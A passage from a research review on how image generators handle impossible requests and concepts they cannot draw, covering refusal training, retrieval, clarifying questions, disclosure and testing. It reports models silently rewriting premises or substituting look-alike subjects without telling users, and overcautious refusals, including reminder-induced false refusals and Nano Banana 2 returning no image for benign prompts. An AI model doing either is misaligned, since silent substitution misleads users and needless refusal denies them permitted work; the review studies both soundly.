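- *Premise acceptance*: the reasoning proceeds as if there were three ponds, either describing ponds that aren't there or never checking the picture.

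Each of the five models either rewrote or accepted the premise in at least 96.8% of its responses, but the balance between the two varied a lot. SenseNova-U1.0 rewrote the premise in 52.5% of its responses, usually by dropping the impossible detail and editing an object that did exist. UniREdit-BAGEL rewrote it in 21.3% and accepted it in 75.5%. In more than half of their responses, BAGEL and Uni-CoT did not check the picture at all. Models identified the problem and then drew anyway in at most 2.9% of responses.

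Premise rewriting, the closest of these to silent substitution, can look like a success because the picture does show a dry pond. But the change is visible in the reasoning, so a program that compared the plan with the request could flag that "third from the left" was missing. Premise acceptance is harder to detect this way because the plan often repeats the user's words.

A request for a concept the model lacks would probably look more like premise acceptance. The plan could mention a kodkod throughout while the picture showed an ocelot. (The annotators labeled only what the models wrote, which may not fully determine what they drew.)

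### Permission to refuse

The reminder made every model refuse more often, but not selectively. BAGEL refused 55.0% of the impossible requests and 28.9% of the possible ones. BAGEL-Canvas was more likely to refuse a possible request than an impossible one. The models with few false refusals, such as UniREdit-BAGEL, also refused few impossible requests.

The two best editors lost only 0.1 percentage points of editing accuracy with the reminder, or about one request in 1,050, although Shi and colleagues describe it as trading editing accuracy for refusals. False refusals are the larger problem, and the editing scores partly hide them, because an edit still counted as a success if the model wrongly called the request impossible and then completed it correctly. BAGEL therefore lost only about two points despite refusing more than a quarter of the feasible requests. Its score would have fallen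 by about another ten points if every refusal had prevented a picture and refusals had been equally common among edits it got right and wrong.

The researchers also tried giving the two jobs to separate models. A vision-language model took the picture and the request and wrote an instruction for an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Without the reminder, Qwen3-VL-8B was the best of four vision-language models at detecting impossible requests. It labeled 53.9% of them impossible, along with only 1.0% of the possible ones. But it could not stop the editor, which produced a picture anyway.

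With the reminder, the vision-language model could stop the editor, but it refused far too many possible requests. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 84.0% of impossible requests and 57.8% of possible ones, and completed edits fell from 61.0% to 20.7%. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused a similar share of impossible requests (83.6%) and fewer possible ones (27.8%), but still completed only 48.9% of the possible edits.

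Shi and colleagues reasonably conclude that separating the jobs doesn't solve the problem, but the result without the reminder is more promising than they suggest. Cancelling the edit whenever Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning called a request impossible would have stopped more than half of the impossible edits and about 1% of the possible ones, without any training. This assumes that a program could recognize those statements as reliably as the judge did, and the judge knew in advance which requests were impossible.

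### Training with impossible examples

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an image editor to recognize impossible instructions before Shi and colleagues did. The model in *CAMILA* marks each instruction as executable or not and makes no edit for those that are not. Its marks were right 90.21% of the time. In one example, the user asks for a vase on the table next to the chair and a yellow sweatshirt on the man, but the picture has no table or chair. CAMILA changes the sweatshirt and skips the vase. This avoids inventing furniture, but the user isn't told why the vase was skipped, so it is neither abstention nor disclosure.

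Shi and colleagues' method, VisTA, trains the model to judge the request in writing before it draws. For a feasible request, the target response is a plan followed by the edited picture. For an infeasible one, it is an explanation of what can't be met, followed by a short text marker and no picture. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{text}}}\sum_i \ell_{\text{text}}(i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{image}}}\sum_i F_i\,\ell_{\text{image}}(i)$$

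Here $\ell_{\text{text}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the written response to example $i$, and $\ell_{\text{image}}$ does the same for the picture. $F_i$ is 1 for a feasible request and 0 for an infeasible one, $N_{\text{text}}$ and $N_{\text{image}}$ count the text and image tokens in the batch, and $\lambda$ is set to 1. The model therefore learns to write from every example but to draw only from the feasible ones. Dividing by the number of image tokens keeps the infeasible examples from diluting what it learns about drawing.

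Ordinary training lacks a target for declining. VisTA supplies one as text, which a unified model can already produce. The same method wouldn't work on a generator that can only output images.

The training set was built in much the same way as the benchmark and has 38,224 pairs, of which 5,200 are mazes. Three people checked a sample of 300 pairs and found two unusable. Training started from UniREdit-BAGEL and took about seven hours on eight GPUs. Shi and colleagues also trained two comparison models. They trained one on only the feasible examples and the other on all the examples, with the explanations replaced by generic refusals that mentioned neither the picture nor the instruction.

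| Model, tested without a reminder | Feasible edits completed | Infeasible requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL (starting point) | 68.4% | 0.4% |
| Feasible examples only | 72.0% | 0.3% |
| Generic refusals | 66.3% | 80.1% |
| VisTA-BAGEL | 74.3% | 93.0% |

VisTA-BAGEL refused only 0.8% of the feasible requests. In ordinary use, impossible requests are presumably much rarer than in this test, so a larger share of its refusals would be mistaken. On impossible requests, premise rewriting fell from 21.3% of its responses to 1.4%, and 91.8% of the responses gave the correct reason for refusing.

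Training on feasible examples alone did not teach the model to refuse, but it produced most of VisTA-BAGEL's gain in editing. The remaining 2.3-point difference is similar to the judge's error rate, so Shi and colleagues conclude only that learning to refuse did not make editing worse.

The VisTA researchers trained each model only once, which isn't enough to establish whether VisTA's 0.8% is typical. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline questions when the accompanying picture was blank or wrong. Across four training runs of the same model, the share of valid questions it declined ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%.

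### Did the model learn to check?

When the model was trained on generic refusals instead of specific explanations, its refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 41.3% on unsolvable mazes, but only from 92.4% to 86.6% on the other six categories, which show everyday scenes. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that written reasoning helps most when the model has to work out the answer from the picture. That seems right for mazes. The high score on everyday scenes could mean that a missing wine glass is easier to spot than a blocked path, or that the model can tell from the wording of the instruction that it should refuse.

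The mazes are good evidence that VisTA-BAGEL doesn't rely on wording alone to decide when to refuse. Both requests in a pair use the same words, so it must have used the picture to refuse 96.0% of the unsolvable mazes and solve 88.0% of the solvable ones.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether refusal carries over to categories the model never saw in training. A model trained without the motion category still refused 90.7% of the impossible motion requests, compared with 91.3% for VisTA-BAGEL. A model trained without mazes refused 94.0% of the unsolvable mazes.

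The maze result is hard to interpret because that model solved only 48.0% of the solvable mazes, and the published results don't show how many of the other 52% it refused. A model that labeled many unfamiliar puzzles impossible would also refuse most of the unsolvable ones. This is less of a problem for the motion result, since the model completed 61.3% of the feasible requests, almost as many as VisTA-BAGEL. But motion may not have been very unfamiliar, because a missing object can make a request impossible in any of the everyday categories.

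### From impossible to unknown

Suppose someone gives VisTA-BAGEL a picture of a cat on a branch and asks it to replace the cat with a kodkod. A correct picture exists, so the request is feasible by Shi and colleagues' definition, and the model should draw it. Every feasible example in the training data has a picture as its target, whether or not the model could draw the subject beforehand. VisTA therefore doesn't train the model to decline such a request, and may even make it more likely to attempt the edit.

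The scoring would also penalize an honest answer. The judge counts a refusal only if the text states that no valid solution exists, and gives no credit for a statement that the model can't do the task. This rule is reasonable for impossible edits, but it would count "I can't reliably draw a kodkod" as a failure to refuse.

Benchmarks in other fields already distinguish between reasons to decline. The *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark*, which covers robots, lists missing capability separately from physical infeasibility and false premises. *AbstentionBench* separates questions with false premises from questions about events after the model's training. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) describes training data that teaches a robot model to reject commands its arm can't carry out. Missing concepts are a harder case, because engineers can use an arm's design to work out what it can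 reach, but nobody has a list of the concepts that an image generator lacks.

Training on impossible requests might still help with unknown ones if the model learned a general habit of declining when something is wrong, but the evidence from vision-language models is discouraging. Ahmed and colleagues found that generic refusal examples did not stop models from answering questions about missing or wrong pictures. Training on those specific situations worked. In that training, the same question was shown with the right picture, a blank one and two kinds of wrong ones.

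VisTA's refusals carried over between categories, but in all of them the model could find the conflict by comparing the request with the picture. A request for a kodkod has no such conflict, so the model would need some internal sign that it can't draw the animal. There may be no such sign if the text encoder encodes "kodkod" almost exactly like "ocelot".

Developers can use the same labels for every editor, because the third pond is missing whichever model receives the request. But the correct label for a bird feeder prompt depends on the generator, because in Bohacek and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one and Kandinsky generally could not.

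Further training can also shift a generator's knowledge boundary. Wang and colleagues trained two generators further and then adjusted a second model that decides when to look things up. This adjustment raised scores on difficult prompts by 2.6 points with the retrained version of Flux.2-Klein-4B, but by only 0.4 with the original. Labels for missing concepts would probably also go out of date as a generator is trained further, though perhaps slowly, because the extra training raised the generator's unaided score on these prompts by only about one point.

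### No generator trained for missing concepts

A search of the research literature found no image, music, sound or speech generator trained to decline concepts it lacks. The search for video generators covered only work on uncertainty, so its result is less certain. Companies may have trained such generators without publishing the work.

The nearest work on video is the confidence map from Mei and colleagues, which marks doubtful regions but doesn't stop the model from generating them. Audio research on abstention concerns models that answer questions in text, such as the speech models Nesterenko and colleagues tested and the music models in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026).

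Some audio systems refuse to generate, but not necessarily because they lack a concept. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o refused to sing from a musical score and suggests that copyright was the reason.

### What the training data would need

Training data that teaches an image generator to decline would have to record what that generator can draw. The date a concept appeared is a poor substitute for that record. *IA-T2I* (2025) introduces 240 test prompts and labels a concept "unknown" if it appeared after a March 2025 update of GPT-4o, and "known but rare" if it is older. By that rule, Myaku-Myaku, which dates from 2022, would be "known but rare" whether or not a given generator could draw it.

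A more direct approach would be to test the generator on each concept:

1. Collect several thousand concepts with reference pictures. Wang and colleagues' 20,188 training prompts, many of which have reference pictures, would be a good start, particularly since they tested BAGEL, the model family that VisTA-BAGEL belongs to.
2. Have the generator draw each concept 20 times from several different prompts, without looking anything up.
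3. Ask people who know the subject to compare the results with the references. Label a concept as known if at least 18 pictures are recognizable and as missing if at most one is, and discard the rest.
4. Put each missing concept in the same sentence as a known one, such as "a kodkod on a mossy branch" and "an ocelot on a mossy branch".
5. For the missing concept, make the target a statement that the model can't draw it reliably, with no picture. For the known one, use a picture that the generator itself drew correctly, so that training doesn't teach it new concepts.

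With 5,000 concepts, this means 100,000 pictures. Generating them would take about 110 hours on one GPU at four seconds each, and checking them would take a person about 280 hours at ten seconds each. A company could afford that, but it would have to repeat much of the work for each generator and after each major update.

Training could also go beyond having the generator imitate refusals. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) first trains models to copy a standard refusal, then to prefer honest refusals to invented answers. For an image generator, the invented answer would be its own picture of an ocelot.

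A model trained on such data might learn only to decline names that look rare. To prevent this, the data should include unusual names that the generator draws well and ordinary words that it draws badly. The test set should contain only concepts that were absent from training, because otherwise the model could pass by memorizing which concepts to decline.

The best counterpart to a maze pair would be a single prompt given to two generators, only one of which has the concept. Developers could start with a model that can draw Grumpy Cat and use concept erasure to make a copy that can't. They could then train each model to decline, using labels from its own pictures and leaving Grumpy Cat out of both training sets. If both then declined Grumpy Cat, or neither did, the training would not have taught them to detect which concepts they lack.

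An improvement in drawing could also be mistaken for an improvement in deciding when to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent benefits of abstention training in language models came largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to decline. VisTA's jump from 0.4% to 93.0% is too large to explain this way, since editing improved by only six points. The risk is greater with missing concepts, because VisTA updates most of the model's weights, and the model might learn a concept that was labeled as missing before training. Developers would therefore need to turn off refusals in the finished model, have it draw the test concepts again, relabel them based on those drawings, and score its refusals against the new labels.

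## What can a system do besides substituting silently or declining?

Refusing to draw a kodkod avoids misleading the user but leaves them without a picture. A system that suspects it doesn't know the animal can instead look it up, ask the user about it, or draw the closest thing it can and label it as an approximation. Researchers have worked mostly on looking things up, the only one of these options that can produce a correct picture when the user doesn't know what the animal looks like either.

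### Deciding when to look something up

In the system that Wang and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, one model does the research and another does the drawing. The researching model, called the reasoner, is a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. It works in three steps:

1. *Gate.* The reasoner lists what the generator probably doesn't know and grades each gap from minimal to critical. Only important and critical gaps trigger a search. For a poster of the Shanghai Tower, it marks the spiral facade as critical, because generators often draw it wrong, and searches for a photograph. For a porcelain teapot on a marble table, it finds no gaps and skips the search.
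2. *Filter.* It picks the search result that fills the gap with the least extra material. For a picture of Atlanta's ultraviolet index dashboard, it chooses the Atlanta page over a generic widget and a skin clinic's website.
3. *Integrate.* It rewrites the prompt to specify what the generator should borrow. For a polar bear beside a dead acacia in the Sahara, the generator takes the tree's branches, bark and lighting from a photograph and invents the rest.

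The gate decides before any image is generated, so one model has to predict what another lacks. Proper names in a prompt are a poor guide to whether the image model will struggle. Wang and colleagues note that Qwen-Image handles many prompts with names well, and that some of the hardest prompts contain few recognizable names.

Searching for a reference image every time would avoid having to guess when one is needed, but it can make pictures worse. The reference can override something the generator already draws correctly, or the generator may copy the reference's background and framing along with the object. The table shows scores for Qwen-Image-2 under three policies.

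| Type of prompt | No search | Search for every gap | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already handled well | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Needs reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Needs facts from text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Searching for every gap lowered scores by about ten points on prompts the generator already handled and raised them by eight or nine points on the others. The other two generators in this test showed the same pattern.

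The results for selective search are harder to interpret because that policy also compares a picture made with search to one made without, and keeps the better one. Having two attempts helps even if the search adds nothing. If both pictures were equally good on average and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 10, keeping the better one would add $10/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 5.6 points. The actual gain on the easy prompts was 5.8. Wang and colleagues don't report the spread, so this doesn't show that search contributed nothing. A fair comparison would also let the generator draw twice without search. The model that chose between the pictures, Gemini 3 Flash, also scores the benchmark.

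### Training the searcher and the generator together

Wang and colleagues argue that a good search policy depends on the generator's knowledge boundary, beyond which looking things up noticeably improves its pictures. Nobody can list everything inside that boundary in advance, so the researchers try to find the boundary through training.

The reasoner first learns the three steps from expert examples. Next, the generator draws several pictures for each prompt using the retrieved material, a judge model ranks them, and the generator is trained towards the best and away from the worst. Finally, the reasoner tries several search plans per prompt with the retrained generator and learns only from plans whose pictures score above that prompt's average. A plan that skips the search can score above average, so the reasoner can learn when not to search.

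The results for Flux.2-Klein-4B are as follows.

| Generator | Who searches | Easy prompts | Search-intensive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nobody | 51.0 | 24.1 |
| Original | Reasoner, before final training | 54.6 | 26.4 |
| Retrained | Nobody | 49.9 | 25.0 |
| Retrained | Reasoner, before final training | 54.0 | 29.2 |
| Retrained | Reasoner, after final training | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| Retrained | Gemini 3 Flash | 55.7 | 31.2 |

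The small reasoner slightly outperforms Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, in the same role. Wang and colleagues use "blind search" to mean both searching every gap and their reasoner before its final training. The reasoner at that stage still has a gate, and it raised scores on the easy prompts by about four points instead of lowering them.

They also conclude that training moved the knowledge boundary outward, because the generator's unaided scores rose. But their definition of the boundary depends on how much search helps, and search helped more after training, which suggests the opposite. On the search-intensive prompts, the partly trained reasoner added 2.3 points to the original generator's score and 4.2 to the retrained one's. Bagel, the other generator they trained, shows a smaller change in the same direction. Some facts may have moved inside the boundary without showing up in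 the average, but training probably mainly made the generator better at using references. If so, better generators may benefit more from search.

The table leaves out an exception. On prompts that need facts from text, the retrained Flux model scored higher without search than with either version of the reasoner.

### Other ways to detect a gap

A system can decide whether it needs a reference by drawing a picture first and checking it, instead of relying on the prompt. *IA-T2I* compares the two approaches on 120 requests for new pictures and 120 for edits, measuring how often each leads to the correct decision.

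| Basis for the decision | New pictures | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone, with worked examples | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Request and first output | 95.8% | 74.2% |
| Request, first output and original picture | – | 80.8% |

Three quarters of the requests in each set need a reference, so a system that always searched would be right 75% of the time. Checking an edit without the original picture was therefore slightly less accurate than always searching. The 90% for new pictures may be slightly too high, because one of the worked examples, a character from *JoJo's Bizarre Adventure*, also appears in the test set.

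*World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) always generates an image first. A language model then splits the prompt into keywords and grades each one as present (1), partly present (½) or missing (0) in the image. A coordinating model uses these grades to decide whether to rewrite the prompt, fetch reference pictures or both. On 100 prompts about memes, news, celebrities and other niche subjects, the method raised the generator's accuracy from 75.5 to 86.8, as scored by a language model.

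This shows which part of the prompt failed, but the grader has to be able to recognize the thing. Rewriting the prompt also risks substitution, because it replaces obscure terms with ones the generator can depict. Changing "kodkod" to "small spotted wild cat" would probably improve the picture, but the picture might still show a similar cat instead of a kodkod.

*Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on prompts selected because they require a search, and leaves the generator unchanged. At each turn, the agent decides whether to search again, read a page or stop. It has no separate test for gaps. On the paper's benchmark, KnowGen, the agent raised Qwen-Image's score from 15.0 to 31.5. It also raised the score of Seedream 4.5, a generator it had not trained with, from 31.0 to 47.3.

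That transfer seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' claim that a search policy must fit its generator. But every KnowGen prompt needs a search, so the benchmark can't measure the harm from unnecessary searches.

Finding the right reference doesn't guarantee the right picture. Feng and colleagues describe a case where the agent found correct information about several characters, but Qwen-Image still drew them wrong. In *IA-T2I*, GPT-4o produced a fully correct new picture for 19% of requests unaided, 48% with automatic search and 65% with references people had chosen.

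### When the search fails

Search is least reliable for things that have just appeared. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a test of 500 prompts from news published in July 2026. To imitate a user who asks right away, they limited searches to results published within three days of each article. They also kept only subjects for which at least four of the first eight image results showed something else. For example, a search for a club's new home kit may return pictures of last season's.

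On this deliberately hard test, the best system built on a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference for 51.5% of the prompts. Ranger-8B, a small model that Li and colleagues trained for the task, found one for 67.2%. It reads about the subject before searching for pictures, checks each candidate against the text and the other candidates, and crops out anything irrelevant. For example, before searching for pictures of a new soft-drink bottle, it learned from the official release that the cap was black.

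Even Ranger-8B failed to find a correct reference for about a third of the prompts. A wrong reference can be worse than none, because the generator may then draw last season's shirt accurately, down to the sponsor's logo, and the user would have even less reason to doubt the picture than if the generator had invented a shirt.

A system could at least tell the user when its search fails, but neither Gen-Searcher nor Son and colleagues' system is designed to. If Gen-Searcher's agent breaks down, for instance because a search tool fails, the generator gets the user's original prompt and draws what it would have drawn without the search. Son and colleagues' system sets a passing score, but if no picture reaches it, the system returns the highest-scoring one.

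### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. *IA-T2I* treats a map of the European Union's member states as a case of uncertain knowledge, because membership has changed over time. A search can find the members in any given year, but not which year the user wants.

Researchers have proposed asking users to clarify ambiguous prompts since at least 2022, when Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues published *Is the Elephant Flying?*. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses its questions using a "belief graph", a list of what the picture might contain, with a probability and an importance for each item. If the prompt is for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the system might estimate a 35% chance of a fork and a 9% chance that the food is American. It would ask about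 the cuisine before the type of wood because the cuisine matters more to the picture.

In their user study, over 90% of participants expected such questions to be helpful. In more than 80% of 550 cases, participants preferred the pictures made with the questions to those made without them.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to choose its own questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. Training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. It made no significant difference when the model could not ask anything, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

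The training also helped real users. In a preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 rounds in which they tried to reproduce a photograph with an assistant's help. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one. Both assistants' questions brought the picture closer to the photograph, but the average improvement was nearly twice as large with the trained assistant. Questions and answers were longer with the trained assistant, but rounds were about a minute and a half shorter.

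These participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the answers. Someone who asks for Myaku-Myaku in order to find out what it looks like does not. M R and colleagues' formula for the value of a question helps to show why this matters:

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

Here $a$ is the question, $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is a possible result and $U$ is the value of $y$ to the user. A question is worth asking only if some answer would lead the system to a better result. Suppose a user wants a picture of a cat on a branch, and the system assigns equal probability to day and night. If a picture with the right lighting is worth 1 and one with the wrong lighting is worth 0, guessing yields 0.5 on average and asking yields 1, so the question adds 0.5.

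Suppose the user wants a kodkod, but the generator can't make a picture of one. Asking which animal they mean doesn't help, because after they answer "a kodkod", the best available picture is still an ocelot. M R and colleagues' training reward wouldn't detect this failure, because it scores the written description, not the picture. A description containing the word "kodkod" would get full credit for that detail.

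Asking a question can help with missing knowledge if the user has what the generator needs. A fan of an obscure game character, for example, may be able to upload a picture or describe the costume. But the system needs a way to detect that it should ask, and a belief graph can't provide one. Hahn and colleagues state that their belief graph represents what the user might want, not what the image model would produce.

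*ProactGen* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to this by showing a draft to the model that asks the questions. The system first makes a rough video in 8 denoising steps instead of the usual 20. A vision-language model looks at the prompt and the draft, asks one to five questions, and adds the answers to the prompt for the final video. The draft shows what the generator fills in by default, so the vision-language model could detect that the supposed kodkod looks like an ocelot, if it can tell the two cats apart.

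On 500 videos, this raised similarity to the intended video from 0.658 to 0.678, while the best competing method reached 0.669. The users were all simulated and could see the intended video. A second test suggests that seeing the draft doesn't help much with identifying objects. In that test, *ProactGen* matched backgrounds better than a method based on the prompt alone (0.162 against 0.154) but objects slightly worse (0.192 against 0.196).

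### Showing that something may be wrong

If the search fails and the user can't help, the system can still deliver something and disclose the problem. The simplest way is a note beside the picture that names the missing concept and its replacement, such as "This shows an ocelot. I have no reliable picture of a kodkod." A unified model could write the note itself. An image-only generator could leave it to the reasoner, which already tracks the gaps and whether the search filled them. However, the note is lost when someone saves the picture and sends it to a friend.

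Marks on the picture, like C3's confidence maps, show which regions are uncertain but not what is wrong with them. They also can't easily show an omission, because a missing raven has no region to mark. Most people don't want red patches on a finished illustration, so the marks would probably have to be a layer that users can switch off.

A literature search found no study of whether viewers understand such notes or marks on generated pictures. In the Midjourney satisfaction study, people were content with a picture that lacked the raven they had supposedly asked for, which shows why some signal is necessary. The study doesn't show whether they would have read a note or changed their minds because of it.

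The evidence for voices is better. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021), a study of people using Amazon's Alexa, found that the assistant's definite tone often confused them and made them slower to realize when an answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that voice assistants should hedge as people do, by sounding less sure.

Listeners pick up vocal cues to a speaker's confidence. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews research in which people judged a speaker to be more confident when the speech was faster, louder and lower in pitch, with fewer and shorter pauses. These cues predict perceived confidence in the same way in synthetic speech. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which delays and fillers such as "um" made a system's answers seem less certain, and another in which utterances with a filler in the middle sounded the least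 confident.

However, most of these studies asked how confident the speaker sounded, not whether listeners understood that a particular fact might be wrong. *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (Pon-Barry and Shieber, 2011) found that even human speakers' own certainty often differed from the certainty listeners heard. Developers also add fillers to make synthetic voices sound natural, so a listener can't easily tell whether an "um" signals uncertainty.

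If a text-to-speech system slows down before reading the surname 東海林 as Tōkairin, the listener may sense doubt but won't learn that the name could be Shōji. Saying "Tōkairin, or possibly Shōji" takes about a second longer and gives them the alternative. That would work in a voice assistant but would spoil an audiobook, where it would be more useful to give the producer a list of doubtful readings. Neither approach helps if the system is confident in the wrong reading.

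### What developers say a model owes the user

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, delivering a watered-down result while pretending otherwise is a form of dishonesty. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about not fully helping. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, prohibits the assistant from misleading users, whether by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

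Both rules are mainly about knowing deception, so adding a gate makes silent substitution harder to defend. A generator that draws an ocelot because it has never learned the word "kodkod" isn't pretending or deliberately withholding anything. But if a reasoner has marked the kodkod as a critical gap, searched for it and found nothing, the system has the information the user needs. Returning the ocelot without comment then looks much more like what both documents prohibit.

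The Model Spec also gives a rough ranking of answers, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking was written for answers to questions. Applied directly to pictures, it would favor declining over a doubtful attempt, but it doesn't quite fit a labeled substitute. If a system draws an ocelot and captions it "This may be a kodkod", that is a hedged wrong answer. The caption "This is an ocelot, because I can't draw a kodkod" is true, so the picture's value depends only on whether the user can use an ocelot.

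### A labeled substitute or nothing?

That depends on what the picture is for and on whether the label will stay with it. Let $v$ be the value of the substitute to someone who knows what it is, $h$ the harm if someone mistakes it for the real thing, and $q$ the chance that this happens. A labeled substitute is better than nothing if

$$(1-q)\,v > q\,h$$

Suppose a game designer asks for a sketch of a kodkod for a jungle level. An ocelot may do almost as well, and declining would only hold up the designer's work. Even if the label gets lost, the worst result is probably that the game shows the wrong cat. With made-up values of $v = 5$, $h = 1$ and $q = 0.3$, the benefit is 3.5 and the expected harm is 0.3.

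For a plate in a field guide, by contrast, the expected harm outweighs the benefit. Readers will compare the plate with animals they see, so an ocelot under the heading "kodkod" would teach them to misidentify both species. The substitute is of little use even to an editor who knows it shows an ocelot, because a blank frame would hold the space just as well. With $v = 0.5$, $h = 50$ and $q = 0.05$, the benefit is about 0.5 and the expected harm is 2.5. The system should therefore decline, even though the label is much less likely to get lost than in the game example.

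The prompt "a kodkod on a branch" doesn't reveal which of these users wrote it. The system can ask what the picture is for, because users know that even if they don't know what a kodkod looks like. If nobody is there to answer, as when a program orders hundreds of illustrations and places them on web pages automatically, probably nobody will read a note either. It would then be safer to return no picture and an error that the program can detect.

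## How can abstention and disclosure be verified?

Suppose a developer reports that an image generator now declines requests for concepts it lacks, and that it refused to draw a kodkod, a small wild cat. To confirm the report, a tester has to show that the generator can't draw a kodkod, that it declined for that reason, and that it still draws animals it has learned. A generator that refused every request for a wild cat, or whose filter blocked the word "kodkod" by mistake, would also pass a test that used only kodkods.

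Even showing that a model lacks a concept is hard, because a wrong picture can have other causes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test of stereotypes in image generators, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation". Every picture they sampled showed a man, although the model can draw women. A tester therefore needs several prompts for each concept, including plain ones such as "a photo of a kodkod". It also helps to know that another model can meet the request. *FineGRAIN* compared methods of detecting failures only on prompts where at least one generator had succeeded and at least one had failed.

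### Finding concepts the generator lacks

Invented words are the easiest to obtain. No training set contains pictures of a "trelvick", but we also can't call any picture of one wrong. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, point out that people tend to link such words to real ones that sound similar. For example, they treat "calve" as an invented word that could suggest both a calf and a cave. When they gave Stable Diffusion an encoding halfway between two nouns, at least two of ten pictures showed both things in 62% of cases. If "calve" produces a calf in a cave, a user might reasonably call that a good interpretation.

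Testers can reduce this problem by choosing the words carefully. *Words that make SENSE* (2026), a study of the sensations that words evoke, excluded invented words that were one letter away from a dictionary entry, shared a stem with one or sounded like one. Names need the same care. Simonen and colleagues note that even "donald" in a Midjourney prompt may bring up Donald Trump.

Testers can also give an invented word a meaning, so that a model's response to it can be right or wrong. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) does this for models that read images by pairing each invented word with a picture. To test a generator, a tester could commission drawings of an imaginary animal and send every request twice, once with a drawing attached and once without. The generator should draw the animal when the drawing is attached and decline otherwise.

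When a subject appeared after a model was trained, the model's image can be checked against correct pictures of it. Li and colleagues can renew their test of newly reported subjects from each month's news, so developers can't train on it in advance. Three annotators checked that each prompt had only one right answer. Without a separate search agent, GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4 out of 100 and Nano Banana 2 scored 34.9. These scores include some credit for parts of the scene other than the new subject.

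But a new concept isn't necessarily missing from the model. A generator that has learned last year's version of a product may come close to the new one by luck. Companies can also update a model or add search without announcing it. Each set of concepts stops being useful once newer models have trained on it.

The strongest evidence would come from holding concepts out of training. A developer would delete all pictures of kodkods and a few hundred other things, train one model on what remains and another on everything, and compare how they respond. Only developers can do this, and it is expensive for a large model. The deletion may also be incomplete. Removing pictures captioned "kodkod" would leave those captioned "güiña", the cat's Chilean name. Similarly, Stable Diffusion learned Thandiwe Newton's face mostly from pictures captioned with an older spelling of her name. A literature search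 found no study that tested abstention this way.

Concept erasure takes fewer resources, but other descriptions may still elicit the erased concept, so *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) includes attacks that try to recover it. Training a model to draw a chosen substitute could also add or remove traces, making the model differ from one that never learned the concept. A refusal mechanism that works when Grumpy Cat has been erased might therefore fail when a model simply doesn't know what a kodkod is.

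### Why a missing image proves little

Some systems return no image for requests they could easily meet. Dai and colleagues sent 1,831 prompts to Nano Banana 2 three times each. The prompts were neutral, meaning they left the stereotyped attribute open. The model returned no image for 21.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 44.0% for prompts about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for profession. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of the same requests.

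One prompt that failed all three times was "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order," though Nano Banana 2 can presumably draw a bartender. Dai and colleagues attribute the refusals to the combination of a demographic noun with a request to describe, which suggests an overcautious safety rule, but they could not confirm this without access to the system. A tester who counted every missing image as abstention would have concluded that Nano Banana 2 abstained about a fifth of the time, without any evidence that it lacked any of the concepts.

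A written reason for abstaining is better evidence than an empty response. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, specifies a different response for each type of problem. For example, if part of the picture is hidden, the model should describe the visible part and explain what blocks the view. If part of the request is unsafe, it should answer the harmless part and refuse the rest. Shi and colleagues use a less strict main measure, which credits a model for stating that an edit is impossible even if its explanation is wrong.

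But the reason a model gives for declining can also be false, so changing the request and observing the result is a useful test. If a generator declines only because it doesn't know what a kodkod looks like, it should comply when given a good photograph of one. The table shows the expected results for different causes, assuming the generator can copy an animal from a reference.

| Cause of the refusal | Photograph attached | Familiar subject instead | Rare name it can draw |
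|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the concept | Draws | Draws | Draws |
| Avoids unusual names | May decline | Draws | Declines |
| Rule against the subject | Declines | Draws | Draws |
| Impossible scene | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Technical fault | Varies | Varies | Varies |

### Judges that may lack the concept too

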